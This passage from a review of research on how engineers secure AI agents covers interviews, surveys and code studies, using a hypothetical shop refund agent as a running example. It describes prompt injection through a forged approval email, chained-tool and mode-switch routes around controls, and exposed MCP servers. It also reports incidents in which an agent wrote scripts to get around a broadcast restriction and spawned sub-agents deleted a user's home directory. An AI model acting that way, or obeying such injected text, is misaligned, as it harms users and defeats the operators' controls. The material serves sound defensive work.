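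Fifteen developers described some risks as belonging to someone else, either because another team had built the component or because the risk fell outside their role. One said "I'm the tech guy" and considered regulation somebody else's concern. Six developers said that other teams had different priorities. One relied on another team's tool, and its owners wouldn't prioritise fixing a vulnerability in it, so the developer's team had to find a workaround. That developer understood the risk but lacked the authority to fix it. Technical training wouldn't have helped much, though skill in persuading other teams might have. *DASP* (2022), a framework for the adoption of software security practices, lists the ability to discuss security with everyone affected as a separate capability.

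Independent developers have no other team to blame, and they generally accepted responsibility. Even so, 10 of the 28 passed some of it on to platforms, model providers or users, and 9 put security off until the product had grown or faced a concrete threat. A small user base limits the damage an agent can do, but nothing forces the developer to return to security later, and an agent is harder to redesign once it is popular.

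Thirteen of the 28 admitted that they sent users' data to third-party services or stored it without encryption. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for both practices, although the two differ greatly in seriousness. Anyone who builds on a model hosted by another company has to send it data, as the refund agent does with every email, so the concern is whether the developer sends more than the task needs and whether users know. Unencrypted storage is more clearly a lapse, and the developer can fix it without giving up the model.

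The clearest case of people knowingly accepting a risk comes from some of the most experienced builders. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering, and a survey of 80 more. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies. Five trained or adapted the models themselves, so not all of the group were downstream engineers.

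Some of their teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might limit the agent's performance. One interviewee said that everyone knew it was dangerous but "we run with our eyes closed" for the sake of efficiency. Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In a third account, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 put performance before safety, so these accounts can't establish how common it is.

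### Controls that make an agent less of an agent

When IBM's developers acted on a risk, many reduced one of the qualities that made their product an agent. The table shows how they did this and gives an equivalent for the refund agent.

| What the control limits | What IBM developers did | Developers (of 35) | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Fixed workflows, hard-coded steps, set response formats | 15 | The model picks from four permitted actions |
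| Access to tools and systems | Narrowly defined tools, reversible actions | 8 | The refund tool pays no more than the purchase price |
| Autonomy | A person confirms or revises the agent's plan | 7 | Staff approve refunds above £50 |
| Breadth of goals | Easier or narrower tasks | 5 | The agent handles damaged items only |

Lee and colleagues see a tension: companies make products more agentic to make them more useful, which creates new risks that developers then reduce by making the products less agentic. One developer said that tools lose value the more you limit them. One team replaced keyword matching with an agent that wrote its own database queries, found that the agent's results were harder to reproduce, and later moved to a predefined workflow.

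How much this matters depends on whether the application needed the capability that the control removes. Capping refunds at the purchase price barely restricts the shop, while requiring staff approval and a fixed list of actions makes it slower and less flexible. The design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues involve the same trade-off between safety and flexibility, so a developer who turns an agent into a fixed workflow may be showing good judgement. Of the 28 independent developers, 10 used fixed workflows, mainly because they worried about hallucinations.

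Other controls at IBM left the agents' freedom largely intact. Fourteen developers checked their agent's actions or results, often with a second model. Thirteen showed users what the agent had done or where its information came from, 11 filtered the data going in or out, and 9 controlled which data and tools the agent could reach. One developer let an agent use both a confidential sales database and Google Search, but never in combination, which kept both tools available while blocking the route by which the data could leak.

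The developers' biggest complaint about their controls, raised by 17 of the 35, was inconsistency. Many of the controls run on language models, so they can fail unpredictably, as the agent does. Developers also commonly wrote an agent's rules into its prompt, and some worried that the agent could break them. Amira made the same mistake with the order database in the earlier example, but these developers could see the weakness in their own design.

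Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on high-risk actions outside the prompt. Software would intercept dangerous tool calls, the agent would run in an isolated environment with least privilege, and a person would have to authorise the most serious actions. About four in five of the practitioners they surveyed rated this approach as effective. This is practitioners' opinion rather than a measurement of effectiveness, but it matches the advice from David C and OWASP.

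Most of the 25 European developers interviewed by Klymenko and colleagues had likewise heard of many of the 19 privacy measures they were shown, but few reported using much beyond anonymisation and data cleaning. They considered several stronger methods slow, expensive or damaging to a model's usefulness. They may have been unusually familiar with the measures, since 13 had doctorates and all received the interview questions in advance. Several of the measures are also applied while a model is being trained, so someone who rents a model cannot use them.

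### The skills that agents demand

Lyu and colleagues asked their interviewees about developers' skills, but for lack of space they left the nine resulting findings out of the paper and point readers to a supplementary package. The paper does cover the skills the work demands. AI now writes much of the code, and 16 of the 20 interviewees said it had sped up implementation. The interviewees put more of their effort into specifying what an agent should do, reviewing generated code and evaluating how the agent behaves.

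Evaluation seems to be the hardest of these. Eighteen of the 20 said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. The same agent can get different scores on two identical runs, so a lower score after a change may be due to the change or to chance. A provider's model update can also alter the agent's behaviour when the engineer has changed nothing. One successful run of the refund agent against a forged approval would therefore prove little. The engineer needs to repeat the test many times, do so again after every model update, and know enough statistics to interpret the results.

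Ten of the 35 IBM developers also struggled to assess risks, for example because they couldn't get enough realistic cases from a client or because nobody could say what a correct answer was. An engineer in that position may add a guardrail without learning whether it works.

Separate engineering jobs are also being combined. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees handled the front end, the back end and the model training alone. This is efficient, but it leaves no colleague who might question, for example, why an agent needs an administrator's key.

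Some interviewees also accepted AI-written code without fully understanding it, because it worked and they had deadlines. Lyu and colleagues call this comprehension debt. One knew there was a "landmine" in the code and carried on anyway. An engineer who doesn't understand how the refund tool works can't say what limits it enforces, even if they know a lot about prompt injection.

### Ignorance or incentives?

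The framework of awareness, motivation and ability gives a rough comparison of the four groups.

| Group | Awareness | Motivation | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM developers | Good on failures that hurt the product, weaker on wider social harm | Engineering cost, competing priorities and divided ownership get in the way | Many controls, but few ways to check that they work |
| Independent developers in China | Good on harmful or false output, weak on attacks | Features come first, and security can wait for more users | Home-made safeguards, with little training and few known tools |
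| AI developers in Europe | Know many privacy measures, disagree about which risks are urgent | Cost, speed and lost usefulness discourage stronger measures | Want clearer guidance and better tools |
| Builders of software engineering agents | Know the dangers, partly from incidents | Some put performance before safety | Know to enforce limits outside the prompt, but lack reliable evaluation |

Ignorance best explains the missing protections among the independent developers. They rarely thought of prompt injection and seldom knew what help was available. Only one had heard of software that generates privacy policies. Six said they left out some protections of their own because they assumed reputable services were secure by default. A short explanation could correct that assumption.

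Incentives explain more of the failures at IBM and among the builders of software engineering agents. Someone who says everyone knows the agent is dangerous won't learn much from a course on its dangers. A manager who allowed an extra week for testing, or refused to launch without it, would probably help more. A third group of failures comes from the state of the field. Knowledge and goodwill won't give engineers a reliable test of an agent's behaviour if nobody has developed one.

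The interviews probably exaggerate the role of incentives. People can't name their own ignorance of a risk as the reason they ignored it, and "we had no time" is more comfortable to say than "I didn't know how". Lack of time and lack of skill are also hard to separate. Suppose creating a restricted database account takes ten minutes for an engineer who has done it before and most of a day for one who hasn't. If the launch is tomorrow, the inexperienced engineer skips it and truthfully tells an interviewer that there was no time. Zhang and colleagues found something similar among independent developers, who said that their unfamiliarity with security code made safeguards too expensive to build.

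The exact counts deserve little weight. Even if the 28 independent developers had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share who would raise prompt injection unprompted would run from under 1% to about 18%. For the share of IBM developers who would mention engineering cost, it would be about 46% to 77%. Neither sample was random, and IBM is a single employer with more governance than most. Its developers were talking to researchers who worked for IBM at the time, which may have made them more guarded. Developers may also have had problems they didn't mention, so the counts are better read as minimums.

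Some of these biases, though, probably make downstream engineers seem more aware of the risks than they typically are. IBM's participants all had experience of reducing risks, the independent developers volunteered for a study about security and privacy, and people generally like to sound responsible. A better sample would therefore be unlikely to overturn the finding that many engineers rarely think about attacks.

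Das and colleagues argue that efforts to change behaviour are likely to work better if they address awareness, motivation and ability together. Lee's *Envisioning and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Consumer-Facing AI Product Concepts* describes Privy, a tool that helps practitioners assess privacy risks. Its users reported improvements in all three, which is encouraging, but this evidence is again self-reported. To separate the causes, researchers could ask engineers to build the refund agent and randomly give some a warning about prompt injection, some a ready-made restricted account, some an extra day, and some no help. If the warning alone made the agents much safer, ignorance would be the main problem. If the extra day helped more, the remedy would lie more with employers than with teachers.

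## What do engineers report doing in surveys?

The interviews covered 108 people, too few to show how common any practice is. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people, but the questions are fixed and researchers can't ask respondents what they meant. Most surveys of people who build agents are also run by companies that want to sell to them.

The most detailed figures come from an academic study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed the teams behind 20 agents with real users. The survey ran from July to October 2025. The researchers publicised it at events about agents, through a Berkeley online course and on social media, so it mostly reached people who already follow the field.

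### How many people answered each question

Respondents could skip most questions, and only 111 of the 306 said what stage their agent had reached. The main findings cover the 86 agents in production or a pilot, but the questions most related to safety got far fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Answers | What the question asked |
|---|---|---|
| 68% of agents run at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% at most four | 60 | How many steps can run "until user input is required" |
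| 74% rely on human evaluation | 31 | Which methods give you confidence in the quality of the outputs (tick all that apply) |
| 69% retrieve confidential or other non-public data | 29 | Which kinds of data the system handles (tick all that apply) |
| 38% put core technical performance first | 29 | Rank five categories by importance |

"User input" in the first row includes a customer's next message, so the row doesn't show that a person approves most of what these agents do. The refund agent looks up an order, pays the refund, sends a reply and waits for another email. Its engineer would truthfully answer "four or fewer", even though nobody at the shop had approved the payment. The survey also asked whether the user acts as an approver, which is closer to what matters for safety.

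The figure for human evaluation comes from 23 of the 31 people who answered. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues say that these teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could tick several methods and didn't have to say which was their main one. The category also includes expert review, citation checks, crowd ratings, and red teaming, in which people try to make the agent fail. An engineer who had an expert read fifty replies before launch would tick the same box as one whose staff check every refund.

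The survey has no separate figure for security because its ranking question grouped security with testing and with connecting the agent to old systems. Pan and colleagues' claim that practitioners put quality and correctness ahead of security comes from their interviews.

The interviewed teams had nevertheless built some strong protections. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in an isolated copy of the real environment. One allowed the agent to call only a restricted set of functions. Another matched the agent's permissions to those of the person using it, but found that the agent could sometimes get around this. Some of these measures serve reliability as much as security, so a team may be fairly secure without ranking security highly. The teams weren't typical, though. Fifteen of the 20 cases came from late-stage or mature organisations, and the researchers found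 many of them through professional contacts. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Ordinary software was not in good shape either

Security practice was already patchy before the current wave of AI agents. In *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) report a University College Cork survey of people who write any kind of software. The survey closed in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so it gives a baseline.

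The researchers asked more than 350 popular programming experts to share the survey with their followers, and at least 50 did. The invitation stressed that people didn't need to know or care about security, which should have reduced the bias towards volunteers keen on security. Of 1,048 frequent coders who responded, 962 passed the screening tests.

Ryan and colleagues listed twelve common security activities, such as testing whether an ordinary user can reach an administrator's functions. For each, they asked, "Are you aware of this practice in your coding environment?" The median respondent knew of six. About 5% knew of none and 2% knew of all twelve. Awareness is an imperfect measure because a developer may not know what the security team does, or may know of a procedure that nobody follows properly. One respondent said their bug-tracking system often failed because nobody had time to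 check the fixes.

The workplace seems to matter more than individual knowledge. Among respondents in organisations, the number of activities correlated at 0.63 with a measure of time, support and priority for security, but at only 0.31 with developers' ratings of their own knowledge. The same people supplied all of these answers, so a developer unhappy with their employer might have answered every question more negatively. Laboratory experiments that Ryan and colleagues cite give better evidence that priorities affect the code. Naiakshina and colleagues asked some developers to store passwords securely and gave others the same task without mentioning security. The request multiplied the odds of a secure solution by up to 30.

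Just over 60% of respondents had never been offered training in software security or privacy by their employer, and only 36 of the 962 described training that was both relevant and at least monthly. More may have had such training, because many of those with training didn't describe it or say how often it happened. Nobody seems to have asked people who build agents the same twelve questions, so it's unclear whether they do better or worse.

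### What the sellers found

*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) gives unusually full details for a company survey. 1Password sells password managers and a product for controlling what agents can access, so it benefits if readers worry about poorly secured credentials. In May and June 2026, it surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in development or engineering and half in IT or security.

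The survey asked how people usually handle secrets (credentials such as API keys and tokens) in their daily work. Respondents could tick several answers. Among developers, 57% used a dedicated vault, 24% wrote secrets directly into code or configuration files, 22% kept them as plain text in a remote code repository, and 20% sent them to colleagues by Slack, email or similar. Only 31% used secure methods alone.

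Those figures are worrying, but the question covers all of a developer's work and doesn't distinguish a test key that opens nothing important from the live key to a payment system. IT and security staff reported more of both the bad habits and the good ones than developers did, and 30% of them said they kept secrets as plain text in a repository. They ticked three methods on average, against the developers' 2.5, possibly because they handle more kinds of secrets. A single percentage for "technical staff" would therefore depend on how many of each group the survey recruited.

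Another item asked respondents whether they agreed that one of their agents had taken "an unintended action after following instructions embedded in untrusted content", and 47% of developers did. That's hard to reconcile with the interviews in China, where only one of 28 developers mentioned prompt injection without being asked about it. The item's wording must explain some of the difference. Respondents tend to agree with statements put to them, and this one includes a cause as well as the unintended action. Someone whose coding agent followed an outdated installation guide could agree with it even though no attacker was involved.

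Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* is about what holds agents back. Docker sells tools for running software in isolated packages called containers, and the report recommends containers as the foundation for agents. The 805 respondents came from an online panel of people who had signed up to take surveys. About a third were leaders, a third worked in DevOps (deploying and running software) and a third developed applications. All had some influence over buying software, so they are more like Docker's customers than like engineers in general.

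In Docker's survey, 40% of respondents chose security or compliance as a barrier to scaling agentic AI. Docker writes that they "cite security as the #1 challenge in scaling agentic AI", but the five barriers it lists add up to 171%, so respondents must have been able to choose several. Elsewhere the report calls operational complexity, at 48%, the "#1 challenge in building agents". Docker's online summary repeats the claim about security, calling it the "top blocker". To its credit, Docker published its methods and admitted that it doesn't know how representative the panel is. It also rejected anyone who claimed to be able to explain "Greenfield as a Service", a term it had made up.

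### Why two surveys disagree

In Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, 15% named security or guardrails as their biggest challenge. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that 52% see security, privacy and compliance as a blocker. These figures and Docker's 40% differ widely, although the three surveys seem to measure the same thing.

Much of the gap between the surveys' percentages comes from wording. Notion asked which layer of the AI stack was "currently your biggest challenge", and its percentages add up to 100, so each person apparently gave one answer. Docker counted everyone who included security among their barriers. Dynatrace's option also mentioned privacy, which gave people another reason to choose it. Security came first on Docker's list and fourth on Notion's, behind evaluation, orchestration, and the cost and speed of running models. Wording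 explains that difference less easily, but the lists also offered different alternatives and the respondents had different jobs.

Surveys also disagree about how many agents act without supervision. Notion ran a survey in May and June 2026 with Vercel, an application host, and Amplify, an investor in technology start-ups. Asked what level of tool permissions their agents had, 25% of respondents using agents said "full autonomy". All three companies gain if more people build with AI. Of the 1,053 respondents, 23% were founders or chief technology officers and 19% were AI engineers. The sample leans towards experienced people, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference where an Amplify partner presented the results.

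The figure was 13% in the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The Alliance, an industry body, questioned 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The difference of 12 percentage points is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but the answers each survey offered could account for all of it. Notion offered three levels: read-only, writing data with a human in the loop, and full autonomy. The Alliance's survey also had an option for agents that act alone on low-risk tasks and get human review for riskier ones, and 53% chose it. The refund agent would fit that option if it paid refunds under £50 by itself and sent larger ones to staff. On Notion's list, its engineer would have to choose between "human in the loop"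 and "full autonomy", and both would be partly wrong. If just under a quarter of that 53% had picked "full autonomy" instead, the two surveys would agree.

Respondents' roles probably explain part of the difference too. Founders can give an agent any permissions they like and will know they did so. Security staff can report only on the agents they have heard of, and 82% of the Alliance's respondents had discovered unknown agents in the previous year. Use of agents was also changing quickly between January and June. To separate these explanations, a survey would need to offer both sets of answer options, in random order, to a mixed group of founders, engineers and security staff.

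Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) seems to show more caution. The company, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers and sells services to their employers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026. It found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes. However, these respondents were mostly describing coding assistants they used themselves, and a developer who watches a coding assistant closely could still release a refund agent that pays customers unattended.

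Counts of past incidents vary for similar reasons. The Alliance found that 65% of organisations had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. CIO Dive (2026) reports a figure of 88% from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, but Gravitee counted incidents that firms had "experienced or suspected".

### What "we have guardrails" can mean

In the Alliance's survey, 66% of respondents said they had clear guardrails defining what their agents may do, but only 11% said that actions outside an agent's scope were blocked automatically. Another 38% required human approval, which can also stop an action if the software waits for the answer. A further 24% logged the action, which helps afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

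Respondents may have been honest in both answers, because people use "guardrail" for very different things. Engineers could call any of the following a guardrail on the refund agent.

| What the engineer set up | In the refund agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | "Never refund more than the purchase price" | The model obeying, even after a persuasive email |
| A second model as a filter | It reads each email and flags likely fraud | Another model, which an attacker can also try to fool |
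| Human approval | Staff confirm refunds above £50 | Someone paying attention, and no run of £49 refunds |
| A limit in the tool's code | The refund tool rejects amounts above the purchase price | Correct code, whatever the email says |
| A restricted account | The agent's key can pay only the customer's original card | Correct settings at the payment company |

Amira could tick "yes, we have guardrails" because of her instruction to the model, and Ben could tick it because of his read-only account.

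Even a list of controls may mix safety measures with features that improve accuracy. When Notion asked which "infrastructure or controls" teams used to manage their agents' behaviour, 73% chose human approvals and 60% access controls. The list also included memory (47%) and retrieval (47%), which supplies documents for the model to draw on. Both can make an agent more accurate, but they don't limit what it can do. Few teams appeared to focus on detecting failures. Only 16% put failed tool calls, which David C advises engineers to watch, among the three things they monitored most closely.

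General questions about confidence are even less useful. For *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026), Harness, which sells software for testing and releasing applications, surveyed 700 engineers and technology leaders at firms that already ran agents and had at least 1,000 employees. It found that 74% were confident their tests would catch a serious failure, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocked every bad release. While 76% believed they could disable or roll back a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes, 33% had an instant kill switch.

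Harness calls this confidence without control. That's partly fair, but it compares a mild belief with a very strict control. A team whose gate allows rare exceptions would fail the first test, and the shop could stop its refund agent in a minute by revoking the payment key, even if it had nothing called a kill switch. Three-quarters of Harness's respondents also thought their agents were secure end to end. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026) commissioned by the identity company Strata, 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. A firm could give both answers, because it's much easier to believe an agent is secure than to prove it to an auditor.

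Harness also checked whether organisations with any particular security control reported fewer incidents, and found no clear difference. The controls may still be useful, since this comparison could hide a benefit if firms add controls after an incident, and firms with better monitoring notice more incidents.

### What a sound survey would ask

A better survey would ask about one real agent and what it can do today. Pan and colleagues told respondents to answer every question about a single system, which stops people from describing their best safeguards across several projects. The questions below also avoid the words "guardrail", "secure" and "autonomous".

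| Proposed question | Answers to offer |
|---|---|
| Think of the agent you most recently released to users. Did you personally write its code or set its permissions in the past three months? | Yes; no |
| Which of these can it do without a person confirming that particular action? | Read customer records; change records; delete records; send messages outside the organisation; move money; run code; none; don't know |
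| Take the most harmful action you ticked. If the model attempted it wrongly, what would stop it? Tick all that apply. | An instruction in the prompt; a check by another model; a rule in the tool's code; the limits on its account; nothing; don't know |
| When did someone last test this by trying to make the agent do it? | Past month; past year; longer ago; never; don't know |
| Where do you keep the live key to the most sensitive system it can reach? | A vault; an environment file; the code itself; somewhere else; don't know |

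Amira would now have to tick "delete records" in the second question and "an instruction in the prompt" in the third. She might still wrongly believe that her account has limits, so the fourth question is about a test. Before launch, the researchers should ask a dozen engineers to explain aloud how they understand each question, and rewrite any that the engineers interpret in different ways.

Recruitment needs as much care, because an invitation that mentions security will attract people who like the subject, and a paid panel may include people who have never built an agent. Samples also need to include small organisations, because leaving them out probably makes practice look better than it is. In the Cork survey, 32% of developers in small organisations and 29% of freelancers had security tools available, compared with 45% in medium-sized organisations. Yet only 1% of Docker's respondents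 worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, and 1Password and Harness excluded such companies.

Finally, researchers should check some of the answers against real settings. Suppose 60% of respondents say that the limits on the agent's account would stop the harmful action. The researchers inspect the agents' accounts of randomly chosen respondents, with permission, and find a working limit for 70% of those who claimed one and 10% of those who didn't. The corrected estimate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%. Engineers who refuse the inspection may well have weaker settings than those who agree, so 46% could still be too high.

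## What do their code and live systems show?

Engineers can be wrong about their own settings, so some researchers have examined the software instead of asking them. They can read open-source code, send requests to servers on the internet, scan developers' computers and collect what companies publish. An agent like the shop's would have private code and settings, which are much harder to study.

### Controls and tests in 157 open-source agents

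*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of agents' code. It covers 157 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity, in May 2026. Each project connected to a language model and let it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or controlling a browser. Nearly half were coding or software engineering agents, including Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, so some of the people who wrote them work for model providers and aren't downstream engineers.

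Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, which controls limited it, what the tests covered, and where a model's decision or untrusted text might lead to a sensitive action. They had to support every label with something in the project's files. The team developed its categories as it went and didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

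Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on their host computer, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation, 70% had sandboxing, which isolates the agent's actions from the rest of the computer, and 66% had rules about which actions were allowed. The first figure is high partly because the category includes both boxes that ask a person to confirm an action and tokens that another program must present before it can use the agent. Tokens keep out unauthorised programs, but they don't give anyone the chance to stop the agent from issuing a bad refund.

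Testing was patchier. Dai and colleagues found security or safety tests in 60.5% of the projects, but only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar adversarial attacks. A security test for the refund agent might check that the refund tool rejects a request for £60 on a £40 kettle. An adversarial test would send the agent an email containing a forged approval and check whether it issues the refund. Adversarial tests need many repeats because the model's answers vary, which probably explains part of the gap.

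The 5.1% may make practice look worse than it is. A team that assumes an attacker can use any of the agent's tools, as David C advises, has good reason to focus on testing the limits on the agent. Browser Use, which controls a web browser, has tests that the agent can't open forbidden websites and that password fields don't reach the model. Those limits help no matter what text has misled the model, but Dai and colleagues still count the project among those without adversarial tests. Some teams may also keep such tests private.

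But engineers who test only the limits are testing for dangers they have already thought of. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which untrusted text might influence a later action, and they report that 97.8% of them, which would be all but one, lacked adversarial tests.

### A limit on one route may not cover another

An agent often has several ways of doing the same thing. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes to similar capabilities in 152 of the 157 projects, and a control on one route doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

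Suppose Ben's refund tool pays no more than the purchase price in the order record, and a colleague later adds a tool for correcting mistakes in those records. Each tool works as intended, but an agent misled by an email could change the price of the kettle from £40 to £400 and then refund £400, which is within the limit. An inspector who checked only for a working cap on refunds would miss this problem.

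Running the same agent in a different mode can also bypass a control. Staff might have to confirm large refunds on the shop's dashboard, while an overnight job that clears the backlog calls the refund tool without confirmation. Dai and colleagues flagged 123 projects where changing the mode might bypass a check. They present these as situations to review and didn't confirm that any was a vulnerability.

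They recommend attaching each control to what it protects instead of to one interface, and writing tests that fail if someone removes the control. The shop could have its payment company refuse any refund larger than the original card payment. That limit would apply to both tools and the overnight job.

### How many applications wait for a person

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) looked for human approval steps in 1,723 open-source applications that connect a model to MCP servers. They used a language model to classify the code. In two checks against human reviewers, more than 96% of its labels were right, excluding cases it marked as unsure.

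Only 37.2% of the applications had a step that stopped a tool call until the user approved it, while 77.2% let users choose in advance which servers or tools were active, and 90.8% kept some kind of log. In 20.0%, the model could call any connected tool because the application had neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools.

The 37.2% seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues' 93%. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Majeed and colleagues counted only steps that make the software wait for a person, so a token passed between two programs wouldn't qualify. Their sample also included less popular projects, with as few as ten stars. The 73% in Notion's survey who used human approvals were describing their own products, many of them presumably private.

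Some applications have no approval step for good reasons. About a tenth of the applications in the sample only manage or pass on connections to MCP servers, and may leave approval to another program. An application that searches public documents may not need approval. But an approval step in the code may do little in practice. In the application 5ire, for example, users can choose to always allow a tool, which then runs without further approval.

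The logging figure also needs careful reading, because an application counted if it recorded at least part of its connections, tool calls or errors. A refund agent that logged only "connected to order server" might count, even though nobody could use that entry to trace a wrong payment.

### Servers that anyone can reach

In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, including software registries and search engines for connected devices, and confirmed 640 MCP servers on the internet (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Padilla tested 414 of them by sending requests to their tools, and found 68 reportable flaws after checking the results by hand.

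Of the 414 servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to their account on another service without sharing their password. Padilla sometimes describes these servers as unauthenticated, but many may have required a fixed key or token instead. Only one scan counted servers whose tools needed no credentials at all, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23%. The tests also left out servers that rejected the opening requests, so the 414 probably include too few of the best-protected servers.

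*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 30% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 41% had no authentication. By this count, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, well below Padilla's 91.8%. The two studies used different search methods, and neither could include servers on private networks.

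Whether missing authentication is a flaw depends on what the server does and who should be able to use it. The shop might run four servers:

| What the server does | Who should be able to use it | Is missing authentication a flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives out opening hours and the returns policy | Anyone | No, but the server should limit how many requests each caller can make |
| Tracks parcels through a service that charges for each search | The shop's agent | Yes, because strangers could run up the bill |
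| Looks up orders | The shop's agent | Yes, because it exposes customers' details; a secret key may be enough, since only one program uses it |
| Lets customers connect their own shop accounts to an AI assistant | Each customer, for their own account | Yes, and a single shared key wouldn't keep customers' accounts apart, so OAuth suits it better |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a customer database that a company had intended for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could search more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses. A count of open servers doesn't distinguish a serious mistake like this from a demonstration that an engineer may have sensibly left open.

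Many servers also don't stay online for long. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 42% were gone three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. Servers rated critical seemed to last longer, since only 9 of the 41 had disappeared. Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run operating system commands without credentials. That count is based on the tools' names and descriptions, so it may include some that run commands only in a sandbox.

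Servers that use OAuth can still be insecure, because engineers can set it up badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaw was letting anyone register a new application without proper checks. But the researchers had selected servers that allowed automatic registration, because they could test those at scale, and had dropped 316 with strict company access controls. The 119 were therefore more likely than most to have this flaw.

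The engineers' instructions were also changing. The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, and later versions added rules based on OAuth. Padilla attributes much of the problem to setup tools that create an open server by default, so some of these results may reflect the tools more than the engineers' knowledge.

### What the source code of 10,121 servers adds

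Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover far more servers than live testing. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Its software combined conventional code analysis with language models and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws.

To check the reports, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment. They confirmed 124 of 150 reports, or 83%. Semgrep, a scanner that works from fixed rules, produced 141 reports on the same servers, and the researchers confirmed 27 of them, or 19%. An engineer who relied on that scanner alone would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

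The sample doesn't show that 83% of all 27,123 reports are real vulnerabilities. Zha and colleagues warn that their total doesn't measure how common confirmed flaws are, and several reports may describe the same defect. The sample also had fewer reports per server than the full collection (1.5 versus 2.7), and a smaller share of its reports involved chains of tools (13% versus 31%).

A chain is a flaw that needs two or more tools, like the refund tool and the price correction tool. The researchers confirmed 19 of the 20 chains reported in the sample. When they ran only the last tool in each chain, they couldn't reproduce any of the 19. This is stronger evidence than the overlapping routes that Dai and colleagues flagged, because these combinations worked when tested. An engineer who reviewed each tool separately could easily have passed every tool.

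The static analysis confirmed 1.24 flaws per server in its sample, compared with 0.16 per server in Padilla's live tests. Reading the code reveals much more than sending cautious requests from outside does. The two studies also looked at different servers: Padilla tested only servers on the internet, while Zha and colleagues included programs that people download and run on their own computers. A tool that can read any file is alarming on a public server but may be intended on a person's own laptop.

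Many of the confirmed problems in MCP software are ordinary programming errors. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) examined 24 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and attributed 18 at least partly to insufficient input checking. That error is much older than language models, so engineers need conventional security skills as well as knowledge of prompt injection. Expertise in AI evidently doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, since three of the 24 were critical flaws in a server written by Anthropic.

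### When someone reports a flaw

How maintainers respond to vulnerability reports gives some idea of whether they can repair their software. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. They found that most of the flaws let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, and that repairing these took substantial code changes. They describe contributors' response as generally slow and inadequate.

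Even large companies take weeks to fix some flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed vulnerability research, Google took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix Chrome flaws reported from outside in 2026. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software companies, allows 120 days. A lone maintainer who took six weeks to fix an MCP server would be about as fast as Google. However, the 53 cases may leave out some of the worst responses, since 35 came from a national vulnerability database, where flaws in abandoned projects may be less likely to be listed.

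Unsolicited reports sent in large numbers lead to fixes much less often. Across software generally, *SoK* found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reported problems. Padilla didn't yet have full response rates for the 68 flaws, but had the impression that individual developers varied widely. Some released a fix within 24 hours, others hadn't replied after weeks, and a few had abandoned code that was still running on public servers.

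Some maintainers are also hard to contact about vulnerabilities. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a risk assessment of open-source MCP servers, notes that not every project had a SECURITY.md file, where GitHub projects normally explain how to report a vulnerability. Writing one takes a few minutes, so its absence suggests that nobody has planned for a report, though a maintainer without one may still fix flaws promptly.

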